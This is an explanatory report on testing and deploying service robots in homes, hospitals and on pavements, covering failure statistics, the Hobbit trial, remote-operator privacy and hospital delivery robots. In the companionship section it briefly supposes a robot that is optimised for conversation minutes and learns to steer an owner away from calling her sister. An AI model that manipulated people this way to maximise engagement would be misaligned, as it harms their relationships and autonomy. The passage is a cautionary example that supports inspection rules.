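A rare failure can happen often in a large fleet. Starship reports 125,000 road crossings a day, so a failure that happened once in 100,000 crossings would occur about 450 times a year.

Even after 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day in a fleet of that size. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the team would need 300,000 clean encounters, which would take more than four years at 200 a day.

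A company can get there faster by enlarging the fleet in steps. Twenty robots with 50 encounters a day each have 30,000 in a month. If none of those encounters involves a failure, the failure rate is probably below one in 10,000. The company can then put out 200 robots, and another month without a failure lowers that limit to one in 100,000. This amounts to testing on the public, which is acceptable for failures that delay someone by a few seconds, but not for ones that could break a hip. For those, the company has to rely on low speeds and a safety layer whose reliability can be calculated before anyone meets the robot.

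Near misses can give an earlier warning because they are more common than collisions. If they happen once in 1,000 encounters, a trial with 10,000 encounters will include about ten. A drop in near misses after a change is encouraging, but collisions may not fall in proportion because the two can have different causes.

### Testing again after an update

An update can break things that used to work. Francis and colleagues suggest using scenarios as regression tests, which a team repeats to check that old problems haven't come back. If the robot blocks a doorway during a trial, for example, the team recreates that doorway in simulation or the laboratory and adds the scenario to its regression tests.

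A team comparing two versions of a robot should look at every scene whose result changed, because the total score can rise even when the new version fails scenes the old one passed. Suppose the old version passed 194 of 200 scenes and the new one passes 195. The new version may have fixed four scenes and broken three, and one of the three may be the only scene with a child in it.

How much testing to repeat after an update depends on what the update could affect. After changing a recorded phrase, the team may only need to check that people understand it. After changing the planner's weights, the team should rerun all the simulations and the laboratory scenarios whose results are most likely to change. If developers retrain the software that recognises people, they should first run it on old sensor recordings, then test it again at the closed site. After any change to the safety layer, the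 team must retest braking and detection on the real machine. If the robot acts on spoken instructions, the team must also retest whether it recognises harmful requests.

Repeated testing can mislead too. Suppose a version must complete 30 runs without a failure. A robot that fails 5% of its runs will pass about one time in five. If the developers make a small change that doesn't improve the robot after each failed attempt, the chance that it passes within five attempts is about 70%. The team should record every attempt and keep some test scenes hidden from the developers while they adjust the software.

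Frequent updates also limit how much evidence a team can collect about any one version. If a fleet has 1,000 encounters a day and the company updates the software weekly, each version gets 7,000 encounters. Even a week without failures shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 2,300. The company can combine weeks if it can show that the updates didn't affect the failure in question. This is another reason to keep the safety layer separate from the planner, because the evidence about the safety layer still applies when only the planner changes.

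### Standard benchmarks or tests for one site?

A standard benchmark lets different teams test their robots in the same scenarios and compare the results. This makes it harder for a company to choose only the tests its product does well on. Small teams also do not need to invent scenarios for problems that others have already found. Trepella and colleagues have published their software, maps and recordings so that others can repeat the tests.

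But a benchmark score depends on the mix of scenarios, and every site has its own mix, so the same robot could suit one building and fail in another. In Turin, DWA with the force penalty succeeded in all five head-on passes and one of the five narrow turns. If those rates held elsewhere, it would succeed in 92% of encounters at a site where nine in ten were head-on passes, but only 60% at a site with equal numbers of each. Five runs of each scenario are too few to trust these percentages, but they illustrate the effect of the mix.

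A team can start with the standard scenarios, then spend a few days at the site counting how often each kind of encounter occurs. It should add encounters that no benchmark includes, such as boarding a particular lift whose doors close too soon. Francis and colleagues recommend concentrating on problems that are frequent or especially dangerous, so encounters with running children should stay in the set even if the team sees few of them.

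If there is only enough money for one kind of test, a benchmark is more useful to a buyer choosing between robots, while a test designed for a specific building is more useful to an operator about to deploy a robot there. However, the operator may design a test that its robot will pass. To make that harder, the operator can write down the scenarios and the definition of failure before the first run, and let people who use the building choose some of the scenarios.

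## What does a private home require of a robot?

When a robot works in an office building, its operator can train the staff, keep the corridors clear and watch what happens. A household has to do all of this itself, usually while busy with other things. Toys and bags end up in places that were clear in the morning. A baby who was crawling when the robot arrived may be trying to climb on it six months later. Visitors, including overnight guests, haven't agreed to share a room with a machine that has cameras.

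Household robots also have to last for years without regular inspection. The American company 1X sells a humanoid for the home called NEO. Its product page, *NEO*, rates the joint drives for 2 million cycles at normal load. A joint that moves once every seven seconds for four hours a day would reach that number in under three years. At three times the normal load, the rating is only 100,000 cycles, or about seven weeks of the same use. A factory has technicians who replace worn parts, but in a home somebody has to notice that an arm has become weak or jerky. The robot should therefore count its cycles and stop lifting things once a part is due for replacement.

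### Three weeks with Hobbit

*Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) describes a 2015 trial in which 18 people aged 75 or over each had a robot at home for three weeks. They lived alone in Austria, Greece or Sweden, and had at least a moderate impairment of sight, hearing or movement. The robot, called Hobbit, had wheels, an arm and a touchscreen. Its main job was to prevent and detect falls, and it could also fetch objects, deliver reminders and play games.

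The researchers excluded homes with stairs, high doorsteps, fixed carpets or pets that roamed freely, and they sometimes had to remove carpets, mirrors, cables and furniture from the rest. They spent two to four days setting up each robot, and participants could phone for help at any hour. The trial therefore left out much of what makes a home difficult for a robot, but the robots still failed often over a total of 268 days of use.

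| Function | Days on which it worked fully, out of 268 |
|---|---|
| Stopping on command | 208 |
| Driving to a chosen place | 183 |
| Emergency call | 155 |
| Following the user | 40 |
| Delivering reminders | 18 |
| Picking up an object | 14 |

When a function partly worked on a given day, Bajones counts that as half a working day, which raises the score for picking things up from 5% to over 20%. But for someone who can't bend down, an arm that sometimes picks up dropped keys may be worth less than half as much as one that always does.

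The stop command didn't work at all on 21 days. One participant told the robot to take a break, but it kept driving around. The participant concluded that it wasn't a safe device to live with.

The robots raised 555 emergency alarms by themselves, about two for every day of use, and no real emergency occurred. Some alarms came during the robot's fitness programme, when the software wrongly classified exercises as a call for help. An alarm could also close a game the person was playing.

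The trial shows why people might have given up the robot, but not when they would have, because nobody could keep it. Participants complained that it was too big, gave off too much heat and had a noisy fan. Most were glad to put their carpets and furniture back. One said, "He's interesting and amusing, but I don't want to live with him forever." None felt that the robot had helped with anything they would have struggled to do alone, although some had exercised more.

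Participants still rated most of the functions as working well, and most expected robots to be helpful in the future. They may have been rating the idea of such a robot more than the robot itself. Bajones argues that developers won't win people over by adding features or making robots look more human, and should first make the existing functions reliable. Companies that sell humanoids are trying to add features, make robots look more human and improve reliability all at the same time.

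### Humanoids for the home in late 2026

1X began taking orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. The robot is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body. In the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that it would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. For any chore it hadn't learned, the owner could book a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely.

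It is unclear how many households have a NEO robot. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called it "upcoming" on 3 November 2026, while *1X*, a profile by Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, says the company has begun its first consumer deployments. It is also unclear how much the robot does alone. A lawyer's article on Mondaq puts NEO's autonomy at 60–70%, but gives no source and doesn't specify whether this is a share of time or of tasks.

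*Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* ("Ironing, watering and cleaning"), from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes an early demonstration of the NEO robot for journalists. NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement. The near-fall is the most worrying of these problems because the robot was unsteady even with a human operator's judgement guiding it.

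1X also lists a top running speed of 6.2 m/s. At that speed the robot would have about 575 J of kinetic energy, nearly 20 times as much as at its walking speed of 1.4 m/s. No household chore requires a robot to run, so the safety layer should keep it from running indoors.

Tau Robotics is renting out home cleaning robots for $30 an hour in a 2026 San Francisco pilot open to 1,000 households, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?*, which draws on a CBS News report. One customer said a person had controlled the robot completely. The company's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said technicians supervise the software and step in when necessary, but also that the robots mostly need people to direct them upstairs and tell them where to vacuum. He expects to phase the technicians out around 2028 or 2029.

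Tau has a strong financial reason to do so. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, so it has to clean for almost 1,700 hours to earn that back, not counting the technician's pay. Koch's figures cover price and growth, but a family deciding whether to let the robot in would also want to know how often it falls, breaks something or needs rescuing. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told CBS that a fallen humanoid may thrash about and hit anyone nearby as it tries to get up, and that people wouldn't want one near a baby.

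Cheaper robots are arriving faster. The Chinese company PrimeBOT began delivering personal robots in seven cities on 1 October 2026, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000). Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports the company's claim that it had built 10,000 by early November. The American company Figure AI put its Figure 03 into homes for early tests in late 2025. Unitree's R1 costs $4,900. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that Unitree, too, tells customers that most tasks will require remote control at first.

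### What the person on the other end can see

1X promises that its remote workers, who are employees in the United States, can connect only after the owner books a session and then lets them in by voice or phone. While someone is connected, the glowing rings on the sides of the robot's head change colour. The worker sees through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye height and can hear what the robot's microphones pick up.

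The company says it will blur people in the picture and that owners can mark rooms the robot may not enter. SMARTmania points out that letters on a table would still be visible, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

Owners can also refuse to let 1X use their data to improve the robot, according to company answers quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. But an owner who opts out of training and then books a worker to fold the laundry will still have a stranger looking around the bedroom. The app should ask for separate consent for training and for letting a worker see inside the home.

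Remote control of home robots may be permanent. In an interview reported by Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, 1X's chief executive said it would "never" disappear and that he uses a NEO to attend meetings when he travels. Owners can pilot their robot from anywhere with a phone and headset. This lets them check whether the oven is off, but it could also let a former partner who still has the password move the robot around the house.

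### A leak, and what might have prevented it

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that pictures taken by robot vacuum cleaners had ended up in closed groups on social media. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another a child lying on a hallway floor. The manufacturer, iRobot, confirmed that test versions of its Roomba had taken them in 2020. It had sent the pictures to Scale AI, a company that pays people to label images so that software can learn from them, and some of those workers had shared them online. iRobot said that it had never sold these versions, that the testers had agreed in writing to send video, and that each robot had a sticker warning that it was recording.

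The surest protection is to process images on the robot and never send them anywhere. A vacuum cleaner can recognise and avoid a sock without sending anyone a picture of it. The Roomba pictures left the home only because iRobot wanted them for training. Realbotix, which makes companion humanoids, sells local processing of speech and images as an optional upgrade. Local processing should be the default, and owners should have to opt in to sharing. It can't protect people during a remote session, though, because the worker needs live video.

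A warning sticker is of little use because it looks the same whether or not the camera is on. Engineers can wire a light to the camera's power supply so that the camera can't run while the light is off. A guest won't know what a coloured light means, so the robot should also say aloud when a person starts looking through its cameras.

Keeping the robot out of the bathroom would probably have prevented the picture of the woman, but not the one of the child. The ban also has to cover what the cameras can see, because a robot as tall as an adult can film through an open bathroom door from the hallway. The software should use its map to black out that part of the picture.

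Software that blurs faces can fail to protect someone's identity even if it rarely misses a face, because one clear picture is enough to identify them. Suppose the software finds 99% of faces, the robot's camera sends 30 pictures a second, and someone is in view for six minutes. Their face will appear in 10,800 pictures, and the software will leave it clear in about 108 of them.

The Roomba testers had signed an agreement, but an agreement with one adult doesn't cover everyone who passes the camera. Mondaq notes that guests in a home with a robot never agreed to anything, and that American law requires a parent's verifiable consent before a company collects data from a child under 13. A robot could use face recognition to check who has consented, but it would then have to scan the faces of people who hadn't. A simpler rule is that anyone present can stop the cameras or end a remote session,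 and no one can consent for another adult. If one of four dinner guests objects, the robot stays switched off for the evening and the hosts do the dishes themselves.

Remote viewing needs limits even when everyone in the home has agreed to it. A remote worker using the robot to fold shirts needs to see only the table and the robot's hands, so the software can crop out the rest of the room. The session should end automatically, and the household should have a log of who connected and for how long. The company can stop workers from saving pictures but can't easily stop them from photographing the screen, so it is better to show them less.

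Deletion comes last because it can't undo a leak. iRobot could delete its own copies of the leaked pictures, but not the ones on other people's phones. Deleting recordings still limits how much there is to steal, especially when an owner sells or throws away a robot that has recorded the same family for years.

China's proposed ethics standard for humanoids, which the industry ministry published on 2 December 2026, would make some of these practices compulsory. It would require informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings and encrypted storage of biometric data such as face scans, Global Times reports. Companies would have to delete data within set time limits and irreversibly erase everything on a robot when it is scrapped. The standard is not in force. The ministry was taking comments on it until 9 December, according to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026).

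### Company and dependence

The Chinese proposal would limit emotional companionship and dependence, require a one-touch exit from emotional mode, and require robots to identify themselves as robots. Global Times reports that robots would have to identify themselves for as long as they are switched on, but Eastern Eye reports that they would do so at each start and give periodic reminders after that.

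Constantly identifying the robot as a machine would help people who might be deceived, such as someone with dementia. It probably won't prevent attachment. Most of Hobbit's users stressed that it was a machine, but one of them felt "happy and compassionate" when it moved its head. When a remote worker is speaking and looking through the robot, the resident needs to be told, and a "robot" label could wrongly suggest that no person is involved.

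There is a case for robots as companions. Another of Hobbit's users said, "I live alone, and the robot is like a treasure." The user explained that little seems new at that age and that the robot gave them something to explore. For someone who has outlived most of their friends and can't look after a dog, the alternative to a robot may be an evening alone. The Chinese ministry accepts this to some extent. It wants companionship and safety functions to stay free of payment barriers, above all for older people, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report *Çin, insanların robotlara aşık olmasını önlemek için yeni kurallar hazırladı* ("China drafts new rules to stop people falling in love with robots").

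The case against it is that companies can profit from loneliness and may promise too much. The carmaker Chery claims that its child-sized robot MoBo will "put an end to loneliness" among older people, according to Antena 3's Romanian news report *China le interzice cetățenilor să se îndrăgostească de roboții umanoizi* (2026). Hobbit's users had expected to become attached to it, but most didn't. Of the 16 people whose results Bajones reports, 10 became more negative about emotions in interactions with robots over the trial. But these people spent three weeks with an unreliable machine that understood little of what they said, so the result is very weak evidence about living for years with a robot that converses fluently and remembers everything.

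Hobbit also had a companion mode, in which it offered to return a favour after each task, for example by playing music. People soon found this so annoying that the researchers cut most of the offers. A more skilful robot could hold people's attention without annoying them. Suppose its software scores each action by how many minutes of conversation follow. If chatting about the past brings 40 minutes and mentioning that the owner's sister is waiting for a call brings 10, the robot will chat about the past every evening instead of mentioning the call, even though nobody programmed it to discourage contact between them.

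Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* reports that guidelines China's science ministry issued earlier in 2026 bar developers from treating longer use or deeper attachment as goals to optimise. This is the most useful of the Chinese rules, because an inspector can look up what the software was trained to maximise. Inspectors should also test behaviour, since software trained to maximise subscription renewals could still learn to encourage longer use or deeper attachment. They could have testers say goodbye to the robot 200 times in different ways and count how often it pleads with them to stay. "Excessive" companionship is much harder to test, and the proposal will need to define it before a manufacturer can know whether a robot complies.

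With those limits, adults who want a robot for company should be free to have one. Stopping them would take away something they say they value in order to protect them from a harm that nobody has measured in household humanoids.

### A son who wants to watch

Suppose Ruth is 81, lives alone and thinks clearly. Last winter she fell in the kitchen and lay there for three hours. Her son Daniel offers to buy her a humanoid robot, on condition that he can look through its cameras whenever he is worried. She would like help with the laundry, but she doesn't want him watching her in her dressing gown.

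Daniel is paying, but the cameras would show Ruth's home and her body, so the decision is hers. Somebody other than Daniel should ask her, because she may agree to his face if she thinks the alternative is a care home. Her friends and cleaner would be on camera too, and Daniel can't consent for them either.

They may disagree less than it seems. Daniel is afraid that she will lie on the floor again with nobody knowing, and he doesn't need to see her breakfast to prevent that. The robot could watch for falls using only its own computer and send him nothing unless it finds one.

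If the robot raised false alarms as often as Hobbit did, Daniel would get about 730 a year and would soon stop answering. So it should first ask Ruth whether she is all right, and call him only if she doesn't reply within a minute. If she replies to 99% of the false alarms, he gets about seven unnecessary calls a year. Daniel can see through the cameras only during a call from the robot, and the robot says aloud that he is looking. Ruth can read the log of his camera use and remove his access without his password.

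This only works if the robot detects the fall. Hobbit's emergency function worked fully on 58% of days, and one user pointed out that a person lying on the floor couldn't reach its emergency button. An alarm button on Ruth's wrist and a phone call every morning would probably protect her better than today's robots, and neither needs a camera. If she still wants the humanoid for her laundry, she can use it with Daniel's access switched off.

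## What do hospitals and care homes require of a robot?

Ruth can refuse to have a robot in her home, but patients and care home residents rarely get to choose. The institution buys the robot, which drives along corridors everyone has to use. Staff are nearby if it gets stuck, but they have other work, so a robot that keeps needing help can end up saving them no time.

### Deliveries, lifts and cleaning

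Most hospital robots carry supplies such as medicines, blood samples, linen and meals. The review *Use of Robots in Critical Care* describes TUG, a robot attached to a medicine cart. Pharmacy staff loaded it and entered the stops, and nurses unloaded it on the wards. People still carried controlled drugs and anything a patient needed immediately. Other robots take medicine to the patient. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* reviews one such system, in which a nurse goes with the robot, checks the medicine and confirms it on a tablet computer.

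Robots can have a lot of trouble with lifts. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse near Seattle, told Proof News in *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* that the delivery robot Moxi often got lost and went back and forth in front of the lift doors because it couldn't determine which lift to take. Eventually somebody had to accompany it. MultiCare, which runs her hospital, has stopped using its 14 Moxi robots, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*.

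A hospital should measure how long people wait for its lifts before it buys robots, because robots that use the lifts will have to wait too. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) simulated a hospital's deliveries and found that lift capacity mattered more than the rule for assigning jobs to robots. In one scenario with only human porters, 55% of deliveries were late when the lifts could handle two trips at a time, and 3% when they could handle four. Carrying things by hand is also sometimes faster than using a robot. At the Chinese hospital in *Application of information-intelligence technologies in pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, staff still delivered most infusions themselves because the two robots had no route of their own and were much slower.

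A robot that visits several wards can carry infection between them, so somebody has to clean it. Siwek and Świetlicka assumed seven minutes of cleaning after each trip with specimens or instruments, plus two minutes of a porter's time. If a trip takes 20 minutes, cleaning fills about a quarter of the robot's working day.

### Patients who can't step aside or say no

A patient who walks with a frame at 0.4 m/s needs 15 seconds to cover 6 m of corridor. If the robot waits 10 seconds for the way to clear and then tries to go round her, it will set off while she is still beside it. Developers should make waiting times long enough for the slowest patients on the ward.

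Patients with dementia or delirium may not understand an explanation of the robot, and some who agree to it in the morning will have forgotten by the evening. Developers can design the robot so that patients have less to agree to. For example, a delivery robot that navigates with a laser scanner and stores no pictures intrudes on patients much less than one that films the ward.

If the robot watches or reminds a particular patient, staff need that patient's consent or, if the patient can't decide, the consent of someone entitled to decide for them. The robot should still leave when a frightened patient tells it to go, whether or not the patient understands what it is. A member of staff also has to be available to do the robot's job. Otherwise, a patient who refuses a robot that brings drinks may go without one.

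ISO 13482 can cover a robot that carries towels, but it excludes medical applications, so a robot that monitors an illness may have to meet the rules for medical devices. Developers should check again which rules apply before adding a function, because a towel robot updated to take a patient's pulse could fall under different ones.

### The same robot on two wards

In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied how people worked at a hospital that used a delivery robot, and found that staff on different wards had very different opinions of it. The robot was a TUG, according to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?* One worker on the post-natal ward called it "my buddy", while people on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying.

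Much of the difference came from how the wards worked. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot explains that the post-natal ward had fewer critical situations and its staff had fewer things to do at once. It also had a maintenance worker who didn't have to transport patients and was always there to load the linen. The robot announced its deliveries without being able to tell whether it was a good moment. An interruption takes a few seconds from someone folding linen, but a nurse working out a dose may have to start again.

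The study covered one hospital, and its wards differed in several ways, so it can't show whether the interruptions or the lack of someone to load the robot mattered more. A hospital can address both by making loading and unloading part of somebody's job and letting each ward replace the spoken announcement with a silent message. It should also try the robot on a busy ward before buying a fleet, because success on a quiet ward is weak evidence that the robot will work elsewhere.

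### Whose time does the robot save?

Suppose, for illustration, that a robot fetches medicine and saves a nurse 6 minutes of walking, but four other people each have to stop for 45 seconds.

| Person | Time gained or lost |
|---|---|
| Nurse who needs the medicine | +6 min |
| Pharmacy technician who loads the robot | −45 s |
| Porter who holds the lift for it | −45 s |
| Cleaner who moves a trolley out of its way | −45 s |
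| Care assistant who unloads it | −45 s |
| Everyone together | +3 min |

The nurse saves 6 minutes, but the net saving is only 3 minutes because part of the burden has moved to four other people, who gain nothing. A hospital that asks only the nurse will record the full 6 minutes.

People also need time to get back to what they were doing. If that takes *r* minutes after each interruption, the net gain in minutes is

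6 − 4 × (0.75 + *r*)

It falls to zero when *r* is 45 seconds. Some interruptions also do harm beyond the time they take. Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Robot, Uninterrupted* that emergency staff are interrupted as often as every six minutes, which increases the risk of errors.

Robots in hospitals have shifted work from some staff to others. The TUG robot cut the average time between a pharmacy receiving an order and sending it out by 29.6% and saved an estimated $14,100 a year, but nurses were unhappy because they now had to sort and store the medicines, which technicians had done before. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* describes a field test at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia in which a robot carried blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory, but laboratory staff had to step outside to collect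 them.

Makers' own figures need checking. Robotics 24/7's *Diligent Robotics humanoid MMR performs one million deliveries* reports a claim that the Moxi robot saved clinical staff more than 575,000 hours. That is about 35 minutes per delivery, but the robot takes 20 to 26 minutes for an average task. For the claim to hold, staff would have had to be slower than the robot and spend little time loading or rescuing it.

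### Two recent studies

Warmbein and Sehn (2025) led a seven-month study on a nuclear medicine ward in Munich, with 16 nurses and two service assistants. Patients there stay alone in their rooms for 48 hours after treatment. Patients used a phone app to ask for water, towels, cool packs or toothbrushes, and a robot with four refrigerated drawers brought them. The app sent all other requests to staff. The researchers only observed the ward in the first month, then introduced the app in the second and the robot in the third.

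They found no direct effect on walking, stress or radiation dose. Nurses made fewer long walks towards the end, but the only significant difference was between the period with the app alone and the later period with both the app and the robot. Neither period differed significantly from the one before the technology arrived. The average recorded dose was 3 microsieverts with and without the robot.

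The robot had little chance to make a difference. Over six months, patients made 657 requests through the app. About a quarter were for care, which left roughly three service requests a day. Staff also had to set up the app and explain it to patients. Fire doors kept the robot out of the ward's other corridor, and people from the manufacturer supervised it until the final month. The patients were in stable health, and there were few visitors or emergencies. A robot might save more time on a busier ward, but it would also get in the way more often.

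Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation used 33,079 real transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg, recorded on 92 days. In one experiment, they ran a 30-day simulation 30 times, with 17 porters working each day. Two robots increased the share of late or unfinished deliveries by 0.37 percentage points, and by 0.82 points among urgent deliveries. The robots needed 56 minutes of human help a day per 100 beds.

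Porters also had less useful free time. The researchers counted only gaps of at least 10 minutes, and the total time in these gaps fell by 11.5 minutes a day per 100 beds. A two-minute job in the middle of a 20-minute gap leaves two nine-minute gaps, neither of which counts.

An earlier version of the model gave the opposite result: two robots reduced lateness by 5.24 points. That version didn't subtract the time porters spend helping robots from their schedules. The researchers also changed the number of porters between versions, so the help probably explains only part of the reversal. They had to assume the deadlines and how long each kind of help takes, and they had no records of actual delivery times to check the model against. The simulation can't predict what would happen in Freiburg, but it is a good reason to distrust any forecast that ignores the time people spend helping the robot.

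### Keeping clear of an emergency

When a patient's heart stops, a robot in the doorway can delay treatment. Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department*, designed software that infers from video how urgent a patient's care is. It uses two clues, which are that severely ill patients tend to have more staff around them and that those staff tend to move faster. The score is

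*S* = *v* × *P* / (1 + *T*)

where *v* measures how fast things move in the video, *P* is the largest number of people visible, and *T* is the number of patients in the department. The software learns routes by trial and error on a map divided into squares. It gains 1 point for reaching its destination, and loses 0.04 for an ordinary square, 0.15 for one beside a less urgent patient and 0.30 for one beside an urgent patient.

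Avoiding one urgent square saves 0.26 points, which justifies a detour of up to six extra squares (ignoring any discount on later points). If the only other route adds more than that, the robot will drive past the resuscitation. A hospital would do better to close the route to robots until the emergency is over.

On one of the four simulated maps, with one way of measuring movement, the robot entered urgent areas an average of 0.3 times per trip, compared with 1.0 and 1.5 times for two standard shortest-path planners. On the other maps, all three planners rarely entered urgent areas. The researchers took their 689 video clips from sources such as medical television programmes and labelled each clip as urgent or not by the number of people that software detected in it. The robot also uses the number of people to judge urgency, so the test shows that it can avoid busy scenes, but not that it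 can recognise a severely ill patient.

It is easy to construct cases where the clues mislead. With illustrative speeds and 11 patients in the department, the scores are

| Scene | *v* | *P* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six staff resuscitating a patient | 0.8 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Eight students following a doctor | 0.5 | 8 | 0.33 |
| Two staff calmly treating a stroke | 0.2 | 2 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.35, the robot keeps away from the resuscitation and ignores the students, but it also ignores the stroke. If the department fills to 23 patients, the score for the resuscitation halves to 0.20, and the robot ignores that too. Taylor and colleagues say that each department needs its own threshold, and that one with many severely ill patients may need a higher threshold so that the robot can still find a path. But if there are so many that the robot can't find a path, it should probably wait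 somewhere out of the way.

The software should have a low threshold for signalling an emergency, because a false alarm sends the robot on a detour and delays a delivery of towels, whereas a missed emergency may leave the robot blocking the team. The exception is when the robot is carrying blood for the patient in the emergency. Keeping away is then dangerous, so staff need to be able to call the robot in or send someone to fetch the blood.

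Even a robot that reads staff behaviour correctly may react too late, because staff who were standing quietly may suddenly start to run. If the nearest place to pull in is 6 m away and the robot moves at 0.75 m/s, it needs 8 seconds to get there. A bed pushed at 2 m/s covers 16 m in that time, so the robot may have to start moving while the bed is still round a corner. A link to the hospital's emergency call system would give the robot more warning than its cameras can, and staff should be able to push the robot aside by hand if the warning fails.

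### When a patient ignores the robot

Assistance robots remind people to take their medicine or warn them that the oven is on. Many are designed to leave the action to the person, to help them stay independent, so a warning is useless unless the person responds. Menon's *Considering human/machine interactions*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, explains why a robot's behaviour around people therefore affects their safety. If a robot interrupts too often, comes too close or doesn't react to what people tell it, they may start to ignore it or switch it off, and then miss important reminders.

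Suppose a robot reminds a care home resident to take her one daily tablet. If the robot speaks only when necessary, she takes the tablet after 95% of reminders and misses about 18 tablets a year. If it also offers snacks and conversation all day, she takes the tablet after 80% of reminders and misses 73 a year. These percentages are illustrative.

Menon recommends that when people are close to giving up on the robot, it should drop or delay prompts that don't affect safety, speak more quietly and approach more slowly. Menon includes offers of food and drink among the prompts the robot can leave out. But offering a drink to a resident who forgets to drink protects her health, so care staff should decide which prompts matter for each person.

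Menon also notes that people are more willing to switch off a robot they regard as just a machine. Making the robot seem more alive might discourage this, but it could deceive residents with dementia. Better timing and a quieter voice would make the robot less annoying without deceiving anyone. A resident's safety shouldn't depend on whether she likes the robot, so if she hasn't responded to an important reminder within a few minutes, the robot should alert a member of staff. Before relying on such a robot, the home should check how many reminders lead to action after three months, when the novelty has worn off.

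### Will patients get more care?

Robots could probably free up nurses' time for care. When there are too few staff, nurses miss or delay some care, and missed care is associated with longer hospital stays and higher death rates, according to *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*. Warmbein and Sehn cite research in which nurses spent up to 21% of their time walking for non-nursing tasks. Some robots can run errands alone. In a Mayo Clinic pilot described in *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics*, a robot moved specimens between two areas and completed every task without an escort.

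However, a hospital can also use the savings to cut posts, and some forecasts could lead it to cut too many. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards*, estimate that robots could replace 62% of nursing work. They collected 199 reports of nursing robots and compared the robots' functions with the care that 7,073 patients received in six Chinese hospitals in 2016. Only 15.6% of the robots were in use, and 71.9% were still designs. Ward rounds made up the largest share of the work they counted as replaceable, followed by psychological and social support. Without ward rounds, the estimate falls to about 39%. A manager who planned staffing around the higher figure would cut the time nurses spend talking to patients and noticing when someone has got worse.

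A nurse who brings a glass of water may also notice that the patient is confused or hasn't touched lunch. Robots should therefore start with errands that don't involve a patient, such as taking samples to the laboratory.

Siwek and Świetlicka point out that completing a delivery, saving staff time and providing extra care are three different outcomes. Hospitals that promise more care should measure how many minutes staff spend with patients before and after the robot arrives, and should not cut staff posts until they have the results. If those minutes don't increase, the robot may still have saved money, but the hospital shouldn't claim that it has given nurses more time with patients.

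## What do pavements and public buildings require of a robot?

A patient annoyed by a hospital robot can at least complain to a nurse, but someone on a pavement often can't tell who runs the robot going past. They also have no contract with the company that runs it and have had no training.

In spring 2026, a delivery robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a Philadelphia street corner. She kicked it by reflex, and it came at her once or twice more. She had only a scratch, but she thought somebody should know. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) describes the half day and roughly ten phone calls she spent trying to report it. Uber's support agent didn't seem to know that the robots were in the city. Avride, the robot's maker, offered to tell its insurer, although she wasn't making a claim. A state consumer office sent her to the parking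 authority, which regulates Uber's cars but not its robots.

Companies in Pennsylvania must report incidents to the state transport department within 24 hours, and Avride did. Members of the public can email the department. Avride's robots also carry a QR code and a phone number, but someone who has just been hit from behind is unlikely to walk up to the robot and scan the code.

### Chicago's pilot

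Chicago's council approved a pilot for delivery robots in 2022. In *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*, the City of Chicago promised to assess whether the robots could work safely "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". Operators would need a permit and have to stay within set zones. The city licensed Coco in November 2024, and Serve started in September 2025, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026) reports that a person always monitors each Coco robot remotely, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves.

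Josh Robertson (named as John Roberts by MyJoyOnline) started a petition after his family had to step out of a robot's way. The petition asked Chicago to pause the delivery robot pilot until the city had released findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reported more than 2,350 signatures by 8 December 2025, and the petition had over 4,300 by May 2026.

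Early in 2026, both companies wanted to cover all of the 1st Ward. Its alderman, or council member, Daniel La Spata, held a meeting and put a survey online. Futurism reported about 500 replies, nearly 83% of them strongly opposed to expansion. CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed* later reported more than 750 replies, nearly 84% of them strongly opposed. La Spata refused the expansion but let Coco keep the part of the ward it already served. People chose whether to reply, and those who disliked the robots had more reason to, so the survey shows that about 600 people objected strongly but not what share of the ward they represent.

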